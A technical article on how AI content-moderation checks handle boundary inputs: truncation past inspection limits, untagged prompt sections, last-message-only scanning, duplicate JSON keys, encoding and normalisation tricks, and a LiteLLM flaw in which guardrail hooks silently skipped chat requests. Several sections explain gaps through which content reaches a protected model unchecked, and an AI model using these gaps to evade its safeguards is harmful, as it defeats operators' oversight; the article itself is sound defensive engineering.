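# Empty, oversized and malformed inputs in AI content moderation

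## What an automated content check does and what a boundary input is

Automated content moderation uses software to judge whether a message, a file or an AI model's answer breaks a policy. A check is the program or model that makes this judgement. Vendors also call it a guardrail, a content filter or a moderation endpoint. The protected model is the AI model whose inputs or outputs the check screens. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes such checks as filters wrapped around a model, separate from any good behaviour the model learned in training. Operators can therefore update a check without changing the protected model.

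The designers of a check usually plan for readable content of moderate length. Real traffic also contains empty messages, all-white images, 300-page documents, replies that stop in the middle of a word and files that no program can open. These are called boundary inputs because they are at or beyond the edge of what the designers planned for. Many are accidents. The system still has to do something with each one, but often nobody has decided what it should do.

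### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a customer pastes a long email thread into an online shop's support chatbot and adds, "Can I still return this?" A typical pipeline processes that message in seven steps, though products merge or reorder some of them.

The pipeline receives the request, usually in a structured format such as JSON, with named fields for the new message, earlier turns of the conversation, attachments and settings. It then extracts the text to check from the fields that a programmer has chosen to count as content. Next it decodes the text from bytes into characters, using an encoding such as UTF-8. Some characters have more than one valid representation, so a well-designed pipeline converts equivalent inputs to a single canonical form before checking them.

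After decoding, the pipeline cuts or splits text that is too long for the check. Language models process text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. A check's inspection limit is the largest input it reads in full, measured in bytes, characters or tokens. These limits vary widely. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, built a small check that reads at most 512 tokens, roughly a page of English. The experiments in *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, set the limit at 8,192 tokens for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 32,768 for another check, DynaGuard-4B. If the email thread exceeds the limit, the pipeline can drop the excess or check the thread in pieces. Each piece has a fixed length, called the window, and the pieces start a fixed distance apart, called the stride.

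The check then scores what is left, the pipeline turns the score into a verdict, and the system acts on the verdict. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this sequence for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. If the check intervenes on the input, the application gets a prewritten "blocked" message and the service discards any work by the model. Otherwise, the service evaluates the model's answer and blocks it, masks the sensitive parts or returns it unchanged. Customers can choose separate actions for inputs and outputs, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

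Some services perform that last step themselves, while others leave it to the application. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes an Azure system that returns an error when it rejects a prompt. When it filters an answer, it normally returns a successful response with a field that gives filtering as the reason the answer ended. OpenAI offers a mode in which the model answers whatever the moderation result, and the scores come back with the answer, so the application has to read them before showing the answer to anyone. If the developer wrongly assumes that the service blocks flagged content, the check still runs but nothing acts on its result.

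### Guard models, scores and thresholds

The simplest checks look for listed words or patterns. A guard model is a machine-learning model used as a check, and two types are common. A classifier reads the text once and returns a number for each label in a fixed set. A generative guard is a language model that writes its verdict as text, such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes after writing out its reasoning.

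Na compared the two builds, a classifier and a reasoning guard, on the same training corpus of 127,465 conversations. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect check scores 100. The classifier, with 395 million parameters, averaged 82.9. The reasoning guard, a published model with 1.24 billion parameters, scored 82.05 and needed about a hundred times as much computation.

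For boundary inputs, that small difference in accuracy probably matters less than the difference in what each build can return. A classifier produces a number for anything it manages to process, including text with no meaning. The same holds for a language model that an operator reads like a classifier. *RePolicy* handles ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, in this way: the evaluation code takes the model's raw scores for the words Yes and No, call them y and n, and computes

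score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

with a threshold of 0.5. Only those two words enter the formula. Imagine a garbled input that leaves the model with a 0.02% probability of writing Yes, 0.08% of writing No and 99.9% of writing something else entirely. The score is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. The pipeline records "no violation found", although the model showed almost no tendency to answer the question.

The people who run a generative guard choose the rules for interpreting its output, including text that fits no expected answer. These rules are not part of the guard itself. *SafeStart* (2026), a paper on the safety cost of running large models with fewer of their components active, used Llama Guard 3 to judge answers. Its rule counted an output as unsafe if it began with "unsafe", and as safe if it fitted neither expected pattern. Of 213,816 outputs, one fitted neither because the guard had written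 an "m" in front of "unsafe". The rule therefore counted what was apparently an unsafe verdict as safe, though this single case does not change the paper's results. For Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models with a middle label, "Controversial", the *RePolicy* code required exactly one safety field and counted the middle label as unsafe.

The check compares the score with a threshold and treats any score above it as a violation. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content. Na describes the usual practice in production as fixing a small false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the check flags) and then measuring how many violations the check still catches. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 mistaken flags daily.

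Thresholds can also differ between prompts and responses. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses in its evaluation, so a score of 0.7 counted as a violation only for a prompt. Azure's filter instead grades content as safe, low, medium or high, and Microsoft sets the default threshold for hateful content at medium for both prompts and completions. Thresholds can also become outdated, and OpenAI warns customers that they may need to recalibrate rules built on its scores as it upgrades the underlying model.

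An input check runs on what the user sent, and an output check runs on what the protected model wrote. Because these are different judgments, Na's classifier has separate labels for a harmful request, a harmful response and whether the model complied or refused. If the model politely refuses a harmful request, only the input check should raise an alarm, though in practice the refusal can also set off the output check if it discusses the harmful subject. Output checks also receive boundary inputs, such as an empty answer or one cut off by a length cap.

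### Two views of one input

The pipeline extracts, decodes and may shorten the customer's message before the check scores it. The protected model receives the message by another route, often with different extraction code, a different way of dividing text into tokens and a much larger input limit. A clean verdict therefore covers only the version the check read, which may differ from the version the model acts on.

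If the email thread is 10,000 tokens long and the check keeps only the first 512, its verdict is based on about 5% of the text. "No violation found" may be correct for that 5%, but the check has not examined the rest, which the chatbot still reads and answers.

Security engineers met this problem long before language models. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls it "interpretation conflict". Its entry, *CWE-436*, describes the weakness as "Product A handles inputs or steps differently than Product B", with A acting wrongly as a result. The conflict is usually found in proxies, firewalls and anti-virus software, which sit between a sender and a receiver, as a content check does. One of the entry's examples is a 1998 paper on network intrusion detection, which showed that operating systems varied widely in how they handled unusual packets,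 so a monitoring program often could not work out how the receiving machine would interpret the traffic.

A narrower form of the conflict is parser disagreement, in which two programs read the same bytes as different content. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, call this a parser differential and point out that the components involved "may individually appear bug-free". Someone who buys or audits a check may therefore miss the fault, because the check can pass all its own tests and the protected model can work as designed even though the two fail in combination.

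The two views can also differ when the input parses correctly. OpenAI's current moderation model accepts text and images, but several of its categories, including harassment and hate, cover only text. For an image without text, the model returns a score of 0 in those categories. This 0 means "not assessed", but it is identical to the lowest score a harmless sentence could get. A separate field in the response lists the input types each score applies to, so a program that stores only the scores can't distinguish the two cases.

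The table below gives the main boundary inputs and the step at which each first causes trouble.

| Boundary input | Example | Step it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | A message field with no characters in it | Extract: there is nothing to pass on |
| Blank | Only spaces and line breaks, or a plain white image | Score: there is content but no meaning |
| Cut off | An answer that stops mid-sentence at a length cap | Score: the missing part could change the judgement |
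| Over-limit | A report longer than the inspection limit | Cut or split: some text may go unread |
| Badly encoded | Bytes that are not valid in the declared encoding | Decode: programs may repair, drop or reject them |
| Malformed | A request with a missing bracket | Receive: programs may disagree about its structure |
| Wrong medium | An audio clip sent to a text check | Extract: the check has no means of reading it |

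Processing before the scoring step can turn one kind of boundary input into another. A pipeline that shortens an over-limit report passes a cut-off text to the scoring step, and a pipeline that deletes invalid bytes can pass an empty one. The check's verdict then applies to the altered text, not the text that was submitted.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check can have three outcomes: violation found, no violation found, or no verdict because the check did not cover all of the content. Many systems store the result as a single true-or-false flag, which cannot represent the third outcome. If nobody has specified what to do when there is no verdict, the system follows its default behavior. A system that lets content through without a verdict fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed.

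MITRE's *CWE-636* classes failing open as a weakness and attributes it to a wish to "fail functional", keeping the product running and holding down administration and support costs. That description is fair for a security product, but in content moderation, whether it is better to fail open or closed depends on how much harm a wrong block and a wrong pass would each do.

The classic design rule is "fail-safe defaults", which says that a system should deny access unless it can show permission. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight principles for controlling access to stored data in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), crediting it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They argued that this rule makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out somebody who should have had access, and that person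 complains. An error in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

Content checks fit this rule badly. A check that searches for violations is the kind of mechanism Saltzer and Schroeder advised against, since it passes whatever it has no reason to stop. There is no obvious way around this, because nobody can list every acceptable sentence in advance. But a system can still apply part of the rule by refusing to treat content as clean until it has a positive record that the check read all of it. Under that policy, an empty result or a timeout no longer counts as a pass. A second principle on their list, "complete mediation", supports the same policy. It requires an authority check on every access to every object, and the counterpart here is a check on every part of the content that reaches the protected model. Saltzer and Schroeder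 thought their eight principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

The term "fail-safe" has since taken on conflicting meanings. For Saltzer and Schroeder it means denial, and MITRE likewise uses "failing safe" for the opposite of failing open. The *fail safe* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a way of stopping that prevents damage to specified resources, although the failure "still might cause a security compromise". In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, "Fail-Safe Mode" means continuing when a check fails to run, which is failing open. Readers who see "fail-safe" in a product description therefore need to find out whether the product lets unchecked content through.

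### Four grades of evidence

Claims about how checks treat boundary inputs rest on evidence of very different kinds, and four grades cover most of it.

The first grade of evidence is a statement in a vendor's documentation, such as OpenAI's account of the zero scores for images. It is good evidence of how the vendor intends the product to behave, but weak evidence of how often a case comes up or whether the product behaves as described.

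A controlled test is the second grade of evidence. A tester might configure a check to block a harmless marker string, place that string at different points in a long document and record where the check stops blocking it. This gives direct evidence of which parts the check read, but only for the version and configuration tested. The results can become outdated without notice. AWS, for example, periodically updates the models behind its guardrails without customers having to do anything.

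The third grade is a published vulnerability, which is a flaw reported in a named product and listed in a public database or a vendor's advisory. MITRE wrote in 2008 that fail-open design problems are rarely reported publicly because they are hard to fix, so a small number of entries doesn't mean there are few flaws.

The fourth grade is use against a live service, where somebody exploited the gap outside a laboratory.

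Software security has a similar scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating the severity of flaws, includes a measure of how far exploitation has progressed. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* page lists its values as unreported, proof-of-concept and attacked. Boundary inputs need the documentary grade as well, because much of the relevant behaviour is a documented choice by the vendor rather than a hidden flaw.

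## Which parts of a request the check reads

A chat request reaches the pipeline as a structured object, and the check reads only the text that the extraction step takes from it. Anything that step skips goes unchecked, however good the guard model is.

### What a chat request contains

The core of a chat request is a list of messages, each with a role and content. The role records where the message came from. The content may be a plain string or a list of parts, such as a paragraph of text followed by a photograph. Requests to AI agents also contain information about tools, which are programs that the application can run when the model calls them.

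| Part of the request | What it holds | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Standing instructions | The developer |
| User message | A question or command | The user |
| Assistant message | An earlier answer | The model |
| Tool definition | A tool's name, description and parameters | The developer or the tool's supplier |
| Tool call | A request to run the tool, with arguments | The model |
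| Tool result | Whatever the tool returned | The tool, often with text from outside |
| Embedded document | A web page, email or file pasted into a message | Anyone |

Many chat interfaces keep no memory between calls, so the application resends the whole conversation with each new message. The protected model reads all of it every turn, but the check reads only the parts that the extraction code selects.

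The selection often happens in a gateway, a program that sits between applications and models. One gateway is LiteLLM, open-source software from BerriAI. When it passes a request to an outside check, LiteLLM puts the texts, images, tool definitions and tool calls in separate fields. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describes another field with the full message list, which a check needs to treat system and user messages differently. A check that reads only the text field may miss the arguments of tool calls. Fiddler, which sells a check that plugs into LiteLLM, lists its coverage of free-text messages and tool-call arguments in separate columns. Buyers can check whether other products make the same distinction.

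### Tags and delimiters

Amazon Bedrock lets developers choose which part of a prompt to check by wrapping it in XML tags, as AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains. If a prompt contains these tags, the guardrail checks only the text inside them. Otherwise, it checks the whole prompt. AWS recommends tagging to improve speed and reduce cost. Its examples of text that a developer might leave untagged are system prompts, trusted search results and earlier turns, which "may have already been evaluated".

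Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, by contrast, does not run on untagged requests to `InvokeModel` and `InvokeModelWithResponseStream`, the two Bedrock operations that use this tagging system. A prompt attack is text that tries to override the developer's instructions or the model's safety training, and it often resembles the developer's instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a developer who tells the model that it is a banking assistant and a user who tells it that it is a chemistry expert. The two sentences have the same form, so the filter needs tags to tell them apart.

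| Prompt sent through these two operations | Other guardrail filters | Prompt-attack filter |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | Check the whole prompt | Does not run |
| Some text tagged | Check only the tagged text | Checks only the tagged text |

Adding a tag can therefore reduce coverage. For example, if the developer of the shop's chatbot tags only the customer's question to switch on the prompt-attack filter, the other filters stop checking the email thread that the customer pasted in. The developer can tag the thread too, since AWS allows several tagged sections in one prompt, but somebody first has to notice the problem, which a test that uses only short questions would not reveal.

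The tag's name ends in a suffix of up to 20 letters and digits. AWS recommends a new random suffix for every request, because a user who could predict the tag could close it early and leave later text outside the checked section. Marks that sit in the same text as the content they mark generally share this weakness. Bedrock's Converse operation instead uses a configuration field in the request's content blocks, which should avoid the problem because nothing a user types can end a block.

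Microsoft's filter for Azure OpenAI has also relied on marks in the text. As Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the service in October 2024, the filter checked the latest user content for four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). To have a retrieved web page or email checked, a developer had to put it between document delimiters and switch on an optional detector for instructions planted by a third party. Microsoft listed no other detector for delimited documents. In Microsoft's example, the document is in the system message. By this description, a hateful passage there would have reached the model without a hate score from the input filter.

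The developer also had to JSON-escape the document, which means replacing line breaks, quotation marks and similar characters with codes so that they aren't read as part of the surrounding structure. Microsoft said this was needed for the safety system to parse the document successfully. Escaping by hand is easy to get wrong. In Microsoft's own example, the email greets "Josè", but the escaped version mistakenly has the code for é. That mistake is harmless, but a missing delimiter or a stray quotation mark could stop the safety system from recognising the document at all, so it is safer to leave escaping to a standard library.

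### Checking only the last message

Some checks read only the end of a conversation. Inworld's *Moderation* describes an endpoint that accepts a whole conversation but classifies only the last message, unless the developer asks for the last several or all of them. Inworld recommends the default for real-time chat because checking more messages takes longer. Kong, a maker of gateway software, has a plugin that sends chat text to Model Armor, Google Cloud's checking service, and it also takes the last message by default. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* says that combining several messages makes the results less accurate, but gives no figures.

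Checking only the newest message saves time and money, because the check should already have read each earlier message when it was the newest. This works as long as every message is the newest at some point and the earlier ones don't change. Ordinary use can break the first condition. A customer who presses Enter too soon sends "I bought this kettle in March" and then "Can I still return it?", and if the application bundles the two into one request, the check reads only the second. The other condition can fail if the application accepts the conversation history from the user's browser, because that history may differ from what the check read earlier. Even when both conditions hold, the check misses meaning that builds up over several messages.

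Vendors also differ on what "last" means. Suppose the shop's assistant gets a question about a delivery, calls a tracking tool and receives a page from the courier's website. The application then sends the conversation back to the model with that page at the end. Inworld's default would classify the page, because it is the last message. Azure's harm category checks, as Microsoft described them in 2024, would run on the customer's question, because that is the latest user content. Kong refers to "the last chat message" in one passage and "the last user message" in another, so a buyer would have to test which one the plugin checks.

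Checks also differ in how they handle content in an unexpected format. Inworld's conversation endpoint accepts only strings and returns an error if a message's content is a list of parts. Kong's plugin inspects chat prompts and responses but not embeddings (numerical representations of text) or other media. Developers find out about an error immediately, but they may not notice for months that a type of content is going unchecked. This problem is especially common with images, audio and files.

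### Duplicate keys

In all of these cases, the check and the protected model agree on what the request contains, and the check simply reads less of it. With parser disagreement, they differ on the contents themselves. JSON offers a simple example. It stores data as pairs, each with a name (also called a key) and a value, and nothing in its basic syntax prevents the same name from appearing twice:

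```json
{
  "message": "Where is my order?",
  "message": "Can I return this kettle?"
}
```

If a request contains two values called "message", one program might search from the top, take the first and stop. Another might store each name and its value in a table as it reads, so that the second value overwrites the first. If the check uses the first program and the protected model's server uses the second, the check scores the first message while the model answers the second, and neither program reports an error.

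The internet standard for JSON, RFC 8259 (2017), recommends but does not strictly require unique names within an object, and warns that software behaves unpredictably when names repeat. Many programs keep only the last name/value pair, as Python's standard library does by default. Others report an error, and some return every pair. A stricter profile called I-JSON, published in 2015 as RFC 7493, bans duplicate names, but it protects a system only if the programs involved enforce it.

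This kind of disagreement has caused at least one serious vulnerability outside content moderation. In 2017 the developers of the database Apache CouchDB disclosed that an ordinary user could become an administrator because its two JSON parsers, one in JavaScript and one in Erlang, chose different values when a user's record listed its roles twice.

A gateway can remove the disagreement without looking for duplicates. It parses the request once, runs the check on the resulting object, and writes a new request for the model from that object. The new request no longer contains the duplicate. This fails if the gateway checks its parsed copy but forwards the sender's original bytes, which is tempting because it saves work.

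### The case for strict parsing, and its cost

A more general approach is to reject anything ambiguous. The best-developed argument for it comes from language-theoretic security, a line of research that Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others set out around 2011. They treat the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, meaning a set of strings that a grammar defines. A recogniser should compare the entire input with the grammar and accept or reject it before any other code acts on it. Many programs instead start work on the part of a request that looks valid and repair whatever doesn't fit. Two programs that repair the same request differently end up with different content.

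One reason to keep formats simple, and to share one parser where possible, is mathematical. For simple formats, such as those a regular expression can describe, an algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept exactly the same inputs. No algorithm can decide this in every case for context-free grammars, a larger class that can describe nested structures. Differential testing, which runs two parsers on the same inputs and compares the results, can find disagreements but can't in general prove that none remain.

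However, the theorem doesn't quite apply to the duplicate-key problem. JSON's basic syntax belongs to a subclass of context-free languages for which the question is decidable. Also, the two programs in the example accept the same text but build different objects from it. A strict rule for content checks therefore has to specify how programs interpret an input as well as whether they accept it.

The main objection to strictness is that it breaks legitimate clients. Jon Postel gave the opposite advice in a 1980 specification for the internet's protocols: be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. A phone app that nobody has updated for three years may send slightly faulty requests that the server has always accepted. If the server becomes strict, the chatbot stops answering the app's users, and they can't fix it.

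Martin Thomson and David Schinazi discuss this trade-off in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023). They acknowledge that stricter handling can shut out participants who are unable or unwilling to change. But they mostly argue against tolerance, because senders have little reason to correct faults that receivers accept, and new software may eventually have to reproduce those faults to stay compatible. They recommend active maintenance, in which people keep updating specifications and software and fix the causes of errors as they appear.

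Rejecting chat requests with duplicate keys should affect very few legitimate clients, because standard libraries write most requests and don't normally produce duplicates. Rejecting every request with an unfamiliar field would be far more disruptive, because AI companies regularly add new fields. A sensible middle course is to reject ambiguous structure and record "no verdict" when a request contains a field that the check does not cover. Before enforcing a new rule, operators can also spend a few weeks logging the requests it would reject, which gives them a chance to find legitimate clients it would block, such as an old phone app.

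### CVE-2026-12797: two checks that ended without scanning

A check can also skip a well-formed request because of a label attached to it. This happened in LiteLLM, a gateway that can run a check as a hook, which is a function it calls just before sending a request to the model. LiteLLM gives the hook the request and a label for the type of call, such as chat completion, image generation or audio transcription.

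Eric-c (2026), in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*, reported that two hooks did not scan ordinary chat requests. One hook searches for banned keywords, and the other sends messages to Azure's content safety service. Each scanned a request only if its label was "completion", but the gateway labelled ordinary chat requests "acompletion", after the asynchronous version of the same operation. The gateway therefore sent these requests to the model without either check.

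An April 2025 copy of LiteLLM's code for the Azure hook contains the same test. If a request has the label "completion" and a list of messages, the hook scans each message whose content is a plain string. Otherwise, it skips the scan without raising an error. The hook writes a line to the debug log when it starts, before the test, so an operator could mistake that line for evidence that the request was scanned.

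Eric-c's description of the two checks as "totally inert" is fair for inputs. It seems too strong for the Azure check as a whole, at least in the April 2025 code, where a separate hook for the model's answers has no label test and would still have scanned answers that were not streamed. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, administrators believe their blocklist and content-safety checks are active, but no input validation runs. The flaw affects only operators who had switched on one of the two hooks, and LiteLLM lists banned keywords among its Enterprise features.

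The official record, VulDB's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), lists litellm versions 1.82.0 to 1.82.5 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, also includes all earlier versions. OSV apparently derived that range automatically from a wildcard in the official record, so it adds little independent evidence. The April 2025 code makes it plausible that the flaw predates 1.82.0, but does not show which label the gateway sent at the time.

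The "Fixed In Version" field in Red Hat's bug report, *CVE-2026-12797 litellm* (2026), was still blank on 23 June 2026, and OSV's entry listed no fixed version on 8 July. Operators therefore can't assume that 1.82.6 is safe just because the list of affected versions stops at 1.82.5. They can test their own installation by adding a harmless marker string to the blocklist and sending it through the normal chat route.

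**Severity.** The published scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, vary a good deal:

| Source | CVSS version | Score | What the score takes into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB | 3.1 | 6.3 | Low impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Red Hat (preliminary) | 3.1 | 4.3 | Low impact on integrity only |
| VulDB | 4.0 | 5.3 | Low impact on all three |
| OSV | 4.0 | 2.1 | The same impacts, and apparently also that exploitation is at the proof-of-concept stage |

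Red Hat's narrower interpretation fits the cause better, since the flaw doesn't let anyone run code or steal data. But all four scores measure damage to a computer system, and the scoring system has no component for harmful text that reaches a model or its readers. A company that relied on one of these hooks as its only input check therefore has reason to treat the flaw as more serious than its scores.

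None of these records reports use of the flaw against live services. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in an assessment attached to the official record on 22 June 2026, put exploitation at the proof-of-concept stage. Shodan's *CVE-2026-12797* gives an exploitation forecast score of 0.002, or a 0.2% chance within 30 days. Both assessments concern attackers, but the flaw did not need one. Although VulDB attributes it to "manipulation" of the prompt, on Eric-c's account every ordinary chat request to an affected installation went unscanned. Such traffic looks normal in the logs, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that no harmful content got through.

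Other LiteLLM checks have failed in similar ways. In code from April 2025, a hook for a scanner called LLM Guard compared the label with a list of five, and if none matched, LiteLLM logged the mismatch and returned the request unscanned. xr843 (2026), in *fix prompt injection detection*, proposed a repair for a check that never ran because the gateway called such hooks only on one class of object and the check belonged to another. One of that check's existing tests has "acompletion" in its name, which suggests that somebody had already dealt with the label there. LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* warns that some older versions could serve traffic without ever running a wrongly registered hook, "with no error and no log line". Newer versions report an error when they load the configuration. But the guide's sample code for new hooks still lists "completion" and omits "acompletion",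 so a developer who copies it could repeat the original mistake.

Reversing the default is an easy fix for the label faults. The hook then scans every request except those with labels the developer has exempted, and it raises an error for any label nobody anticipated. Kong made a comparable change in version 3.14 of its gateway. Its plugin used to ignore any type of Model Armor filter result it did not recognise, and now it blocks the request. Legitimate requests can fail as a result, and Kong tells customers to make sure their Model Armor settings include only filter types the plugin supports.

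## Character encodings and invisible characters

Two programs can decode the same bytes into different characters. The check and the model it protects may therefore receive different text even if both read the same field of the same request.

### One word at four levels

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the worldwide standard for text, gives each character a number called a code point, which programmers write as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. An encoding such as UTF-8 specifies which bytes represent each code point. Several code points can appear to a reader as one character. A language model's tokenizer divides the text into tokens, which need not match any of these units.

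The word "café" has two valid forms in Unicode, because é can be a single code point or a plain e followed by a separate accent:

| Level | é as one code point | e plus a separate accent |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 (five) | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 (six) |
| Code points | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 (four) | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 (five) |
| Displayed characters | c, a, f, é (four) | c, a, f, é (four) |
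| Tokens, for example | caf, é (two) | caf, e, accent (three) |

The tokens are only an illustration, since each model family has its own tokenizer. The two forms look the same on screen, but a blocklist that compares code points treats them as different words. A form that accepts at most four "characters" might accept both, one or neither, depending on what its programmer counted as a character.

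### Declared encodings and invalid bytes

A request or file normally declares its encoding, but the declaration can be wrong. The bytes 63 61 66 C3 A9 spell "café" in UTF-8. In ISO-8859-1, an older encoding for Western European languages that uses one byte per character, the same bytes spell "cafÃ©". A program that reads UTF-8 text as ISO-8859-1 gets no error, because every byte has a meaning in ISO-8859-1. English letters have identical bytes in both encodings, so a team that tests its moderation check only in English won't notice the fault. A Russian message would turn into gibberish, and a classifier would still score it.

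Reading ISO-8859-1 text as UTF-8 can produce invalid input. In ISO-8859-1, "café" is 63 61 66 E9, and E9 on its own is not valid UTF-8. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) warns in its C coding standard that UTF-8 decoders do not handle such input uniformly.

Suppose an old email program writes "We are not able to refund you" in ISO-8859-1, with a non-breaking space (byte A0) between "not" and "able". The shop's pipeline then reads the email as UTF-8, where a lone A0 is invalid.

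| What the decoder does | Text that the check receives |
|---|---|
| Rejects the input | None, because the pipeline returns an error |
| Drops the byte | We are notable to refund you |
| Replaces the byte | We are not�able to refund you |
| Falls back on ISO-8859-1 | We are not able to refund you |

The fallback happens to be right in this example, but it is risky as a general rule. ISO-8859-1 accepts any bytes, including a damaged file or Russian text in some other old encoding, so the pipeline gets no error when the decoded text is wrong.

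The Unicode Consortium lets programs report an error or insert the replacement character, U+FFFD, when they find invalid bytes. It strongly discourages silently dropping the bytes because the text on either side can join up and take on a new meaning. The Mozilla developer Henri Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, pointed out that version 10.0 of the Unicode Standard still gave dropping as an example of acceptable handling, although it is more dangerous than the alternatives. The current wording omits that example. Dropping bytes can also reduce a Russian message in an old encoding to little more than spaces and punctuation.

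Replacing invalid bytes leaves visible characters that a pipeline can count. But the standard does not fix how many replacement characters a run of invalid bytes should produce, as Sivonen explains in *How Many REPLACEMENT CHARACTERs?*. Two correct decoders can therefore produce texts of different lengths from the same bytes. If a check reports a phone number at characters 40 to 55 and another program masks those positions in its own copy, it may mask the wrong characters.

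### Normalisation

Normalisation converts equivalent texts to a single form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two types of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave the same, like the two forms of "café". Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may look or behave differently, such as a superscript ⁹ and an ordinary 9.

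The normalization form NFC deals only with canonical equivalence. It splits each character into its parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and recombines the parts where a single code point exists. NFKC does the same but also replaces compatibility characters with their plain equivalents.

| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e plus a separate accent | é | é |
| "oﬃce" with one character for "ffi" | Unchanged | office |
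| 10⁵ | Unchanged | 105 |
| 1½ | Unchanged | 11⁄2 |
| Latin a and Cyrillic а | Still different | Still different |

NFC is suitable for nearly all text, and the web standards body W3C recommends it for all web content. NFKC is useful for matching keywords, because someone searching for "office" probably also wants the version with joined letters, which often comes from a PDF. But the Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFKC would change 1½ teaspoons in a recipe to 11⁄2, and 10⁵ cells in a laboratory report to 105.

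A pipeline that assembles text from several message parts should join the parts, normalise the result and only then split it for checking. Joining two normalised strings can produce an unnormalised one, for instance if the second starts with an accent that attaches to the last letter of the first. Splitting a normalised string does not cause this problem. It also helps if all components use the same version of Unicode, because older software can't correctly normalise characters added in later versions.

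### Look-alike and invisible characters

Neither form merges look-alikes from different alphabets. Latin a (U+0061) and Cyrillic а (U+0430) are separate letters, and Russian text needs the Cyrillic one. Finding look-alikes requires a table of confusable characters.

Security guides often cite the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* (2010), or technical report 36, on this subject, but it is out of date. The Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report* notice explains that nobody has maintained the report since 2014 and that its recommendations may be misleading. The notice points to newer standards, including number 39, which contains the Consortium's list of look-alike characters. An auditor who finds report 36 cited in a product's documentation has reason to ask which standard the code follows.

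Unicode also includes characters with no visible shape. UnicodeFYI's *The Unicode Odyssey* lists several and their uses. The zero-width space marks a place where a word may break, the zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from joining, and the zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one. Other invisible characters control the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text. People often copy invisible characters into messages by accident from web pages and documents, and a message containing only these characters looks blank but is not empty.

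### Decoding before checking

MITRE's *CWE-180* describes the mistake of validating input before converting it to canonical form. In its example, a program accepts a file path only if it starts with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the path leads out of the permitted folder. The fix is to resolve the path before testing it. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. In web addresses, "%25" encodes a percent sign and "%41" encodes A, so "%2541" becomes "%41" after one round of decoding and "A" after two. If the check decodes once and a later program decodes again, the model receives text that was never checked.

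The best-known failure of this kind involved UTF-8. The backslash has the code point 5C, or 1011100 in binary, and fits in one byte. UTF-8 also has a two-byte pattern, 110yyyyy 10xxxxxx, which holds 11 bits. Padding the backslash to 00001011100 and filling in the pattern gives the bytes C1 9C, called an overlong form because it uses more bytes than the character needs. An early edition of the Unicode Consortium's security report used the same character to explain the danger. A filter that checks for the byte 5C doesn't find it and lets the text through, and a later component converts C1 9C into a backslash.

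Microsoft (2000) disclosed in a security bulletin that visitors to sites running its IIS web server could use malformed addresses to access files outside the web folders and run programs there. It attributed the flaw to "a canonicalization error". A patch released two months earlier for a different flaw already fixed this one by treating the malformed addresses as invalid. In a later blog post, Microsoft (2008) identified the cause as overlong UTF-8 and reported that the Nimda worm had exploited the flaw and that the same type of bug had just turned up in Apache Tomcat, another web server.

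When the bulletin came out, the Unicode standard barred programs from writing overlong forms but not from reading them. The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigendum #1* (2000) barred reading them too, about three weeks later. Standard libraries now reject overlong forms, so this case should be rare.

It is still easy to make the underlying mistake of decoding text after checking it. A shop's web page might send "caf&eacute;", using the HTML code for é. If the application converts that code after the check, the blocklist is applied to "caf&eacute;" but the chatbot receives "café". A developer can avoid this by listing every conversion between the input and the model and moving the check after the last one.

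### Different tokenizers

Even when a guard model and the model it protects are given the same characters, they usually receive different tokens if they come from different developers. One tokenizer might divide "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and another into "unhelp" and "ful". This is normally harmless, because each model was trained on text split by its own tokenizer.

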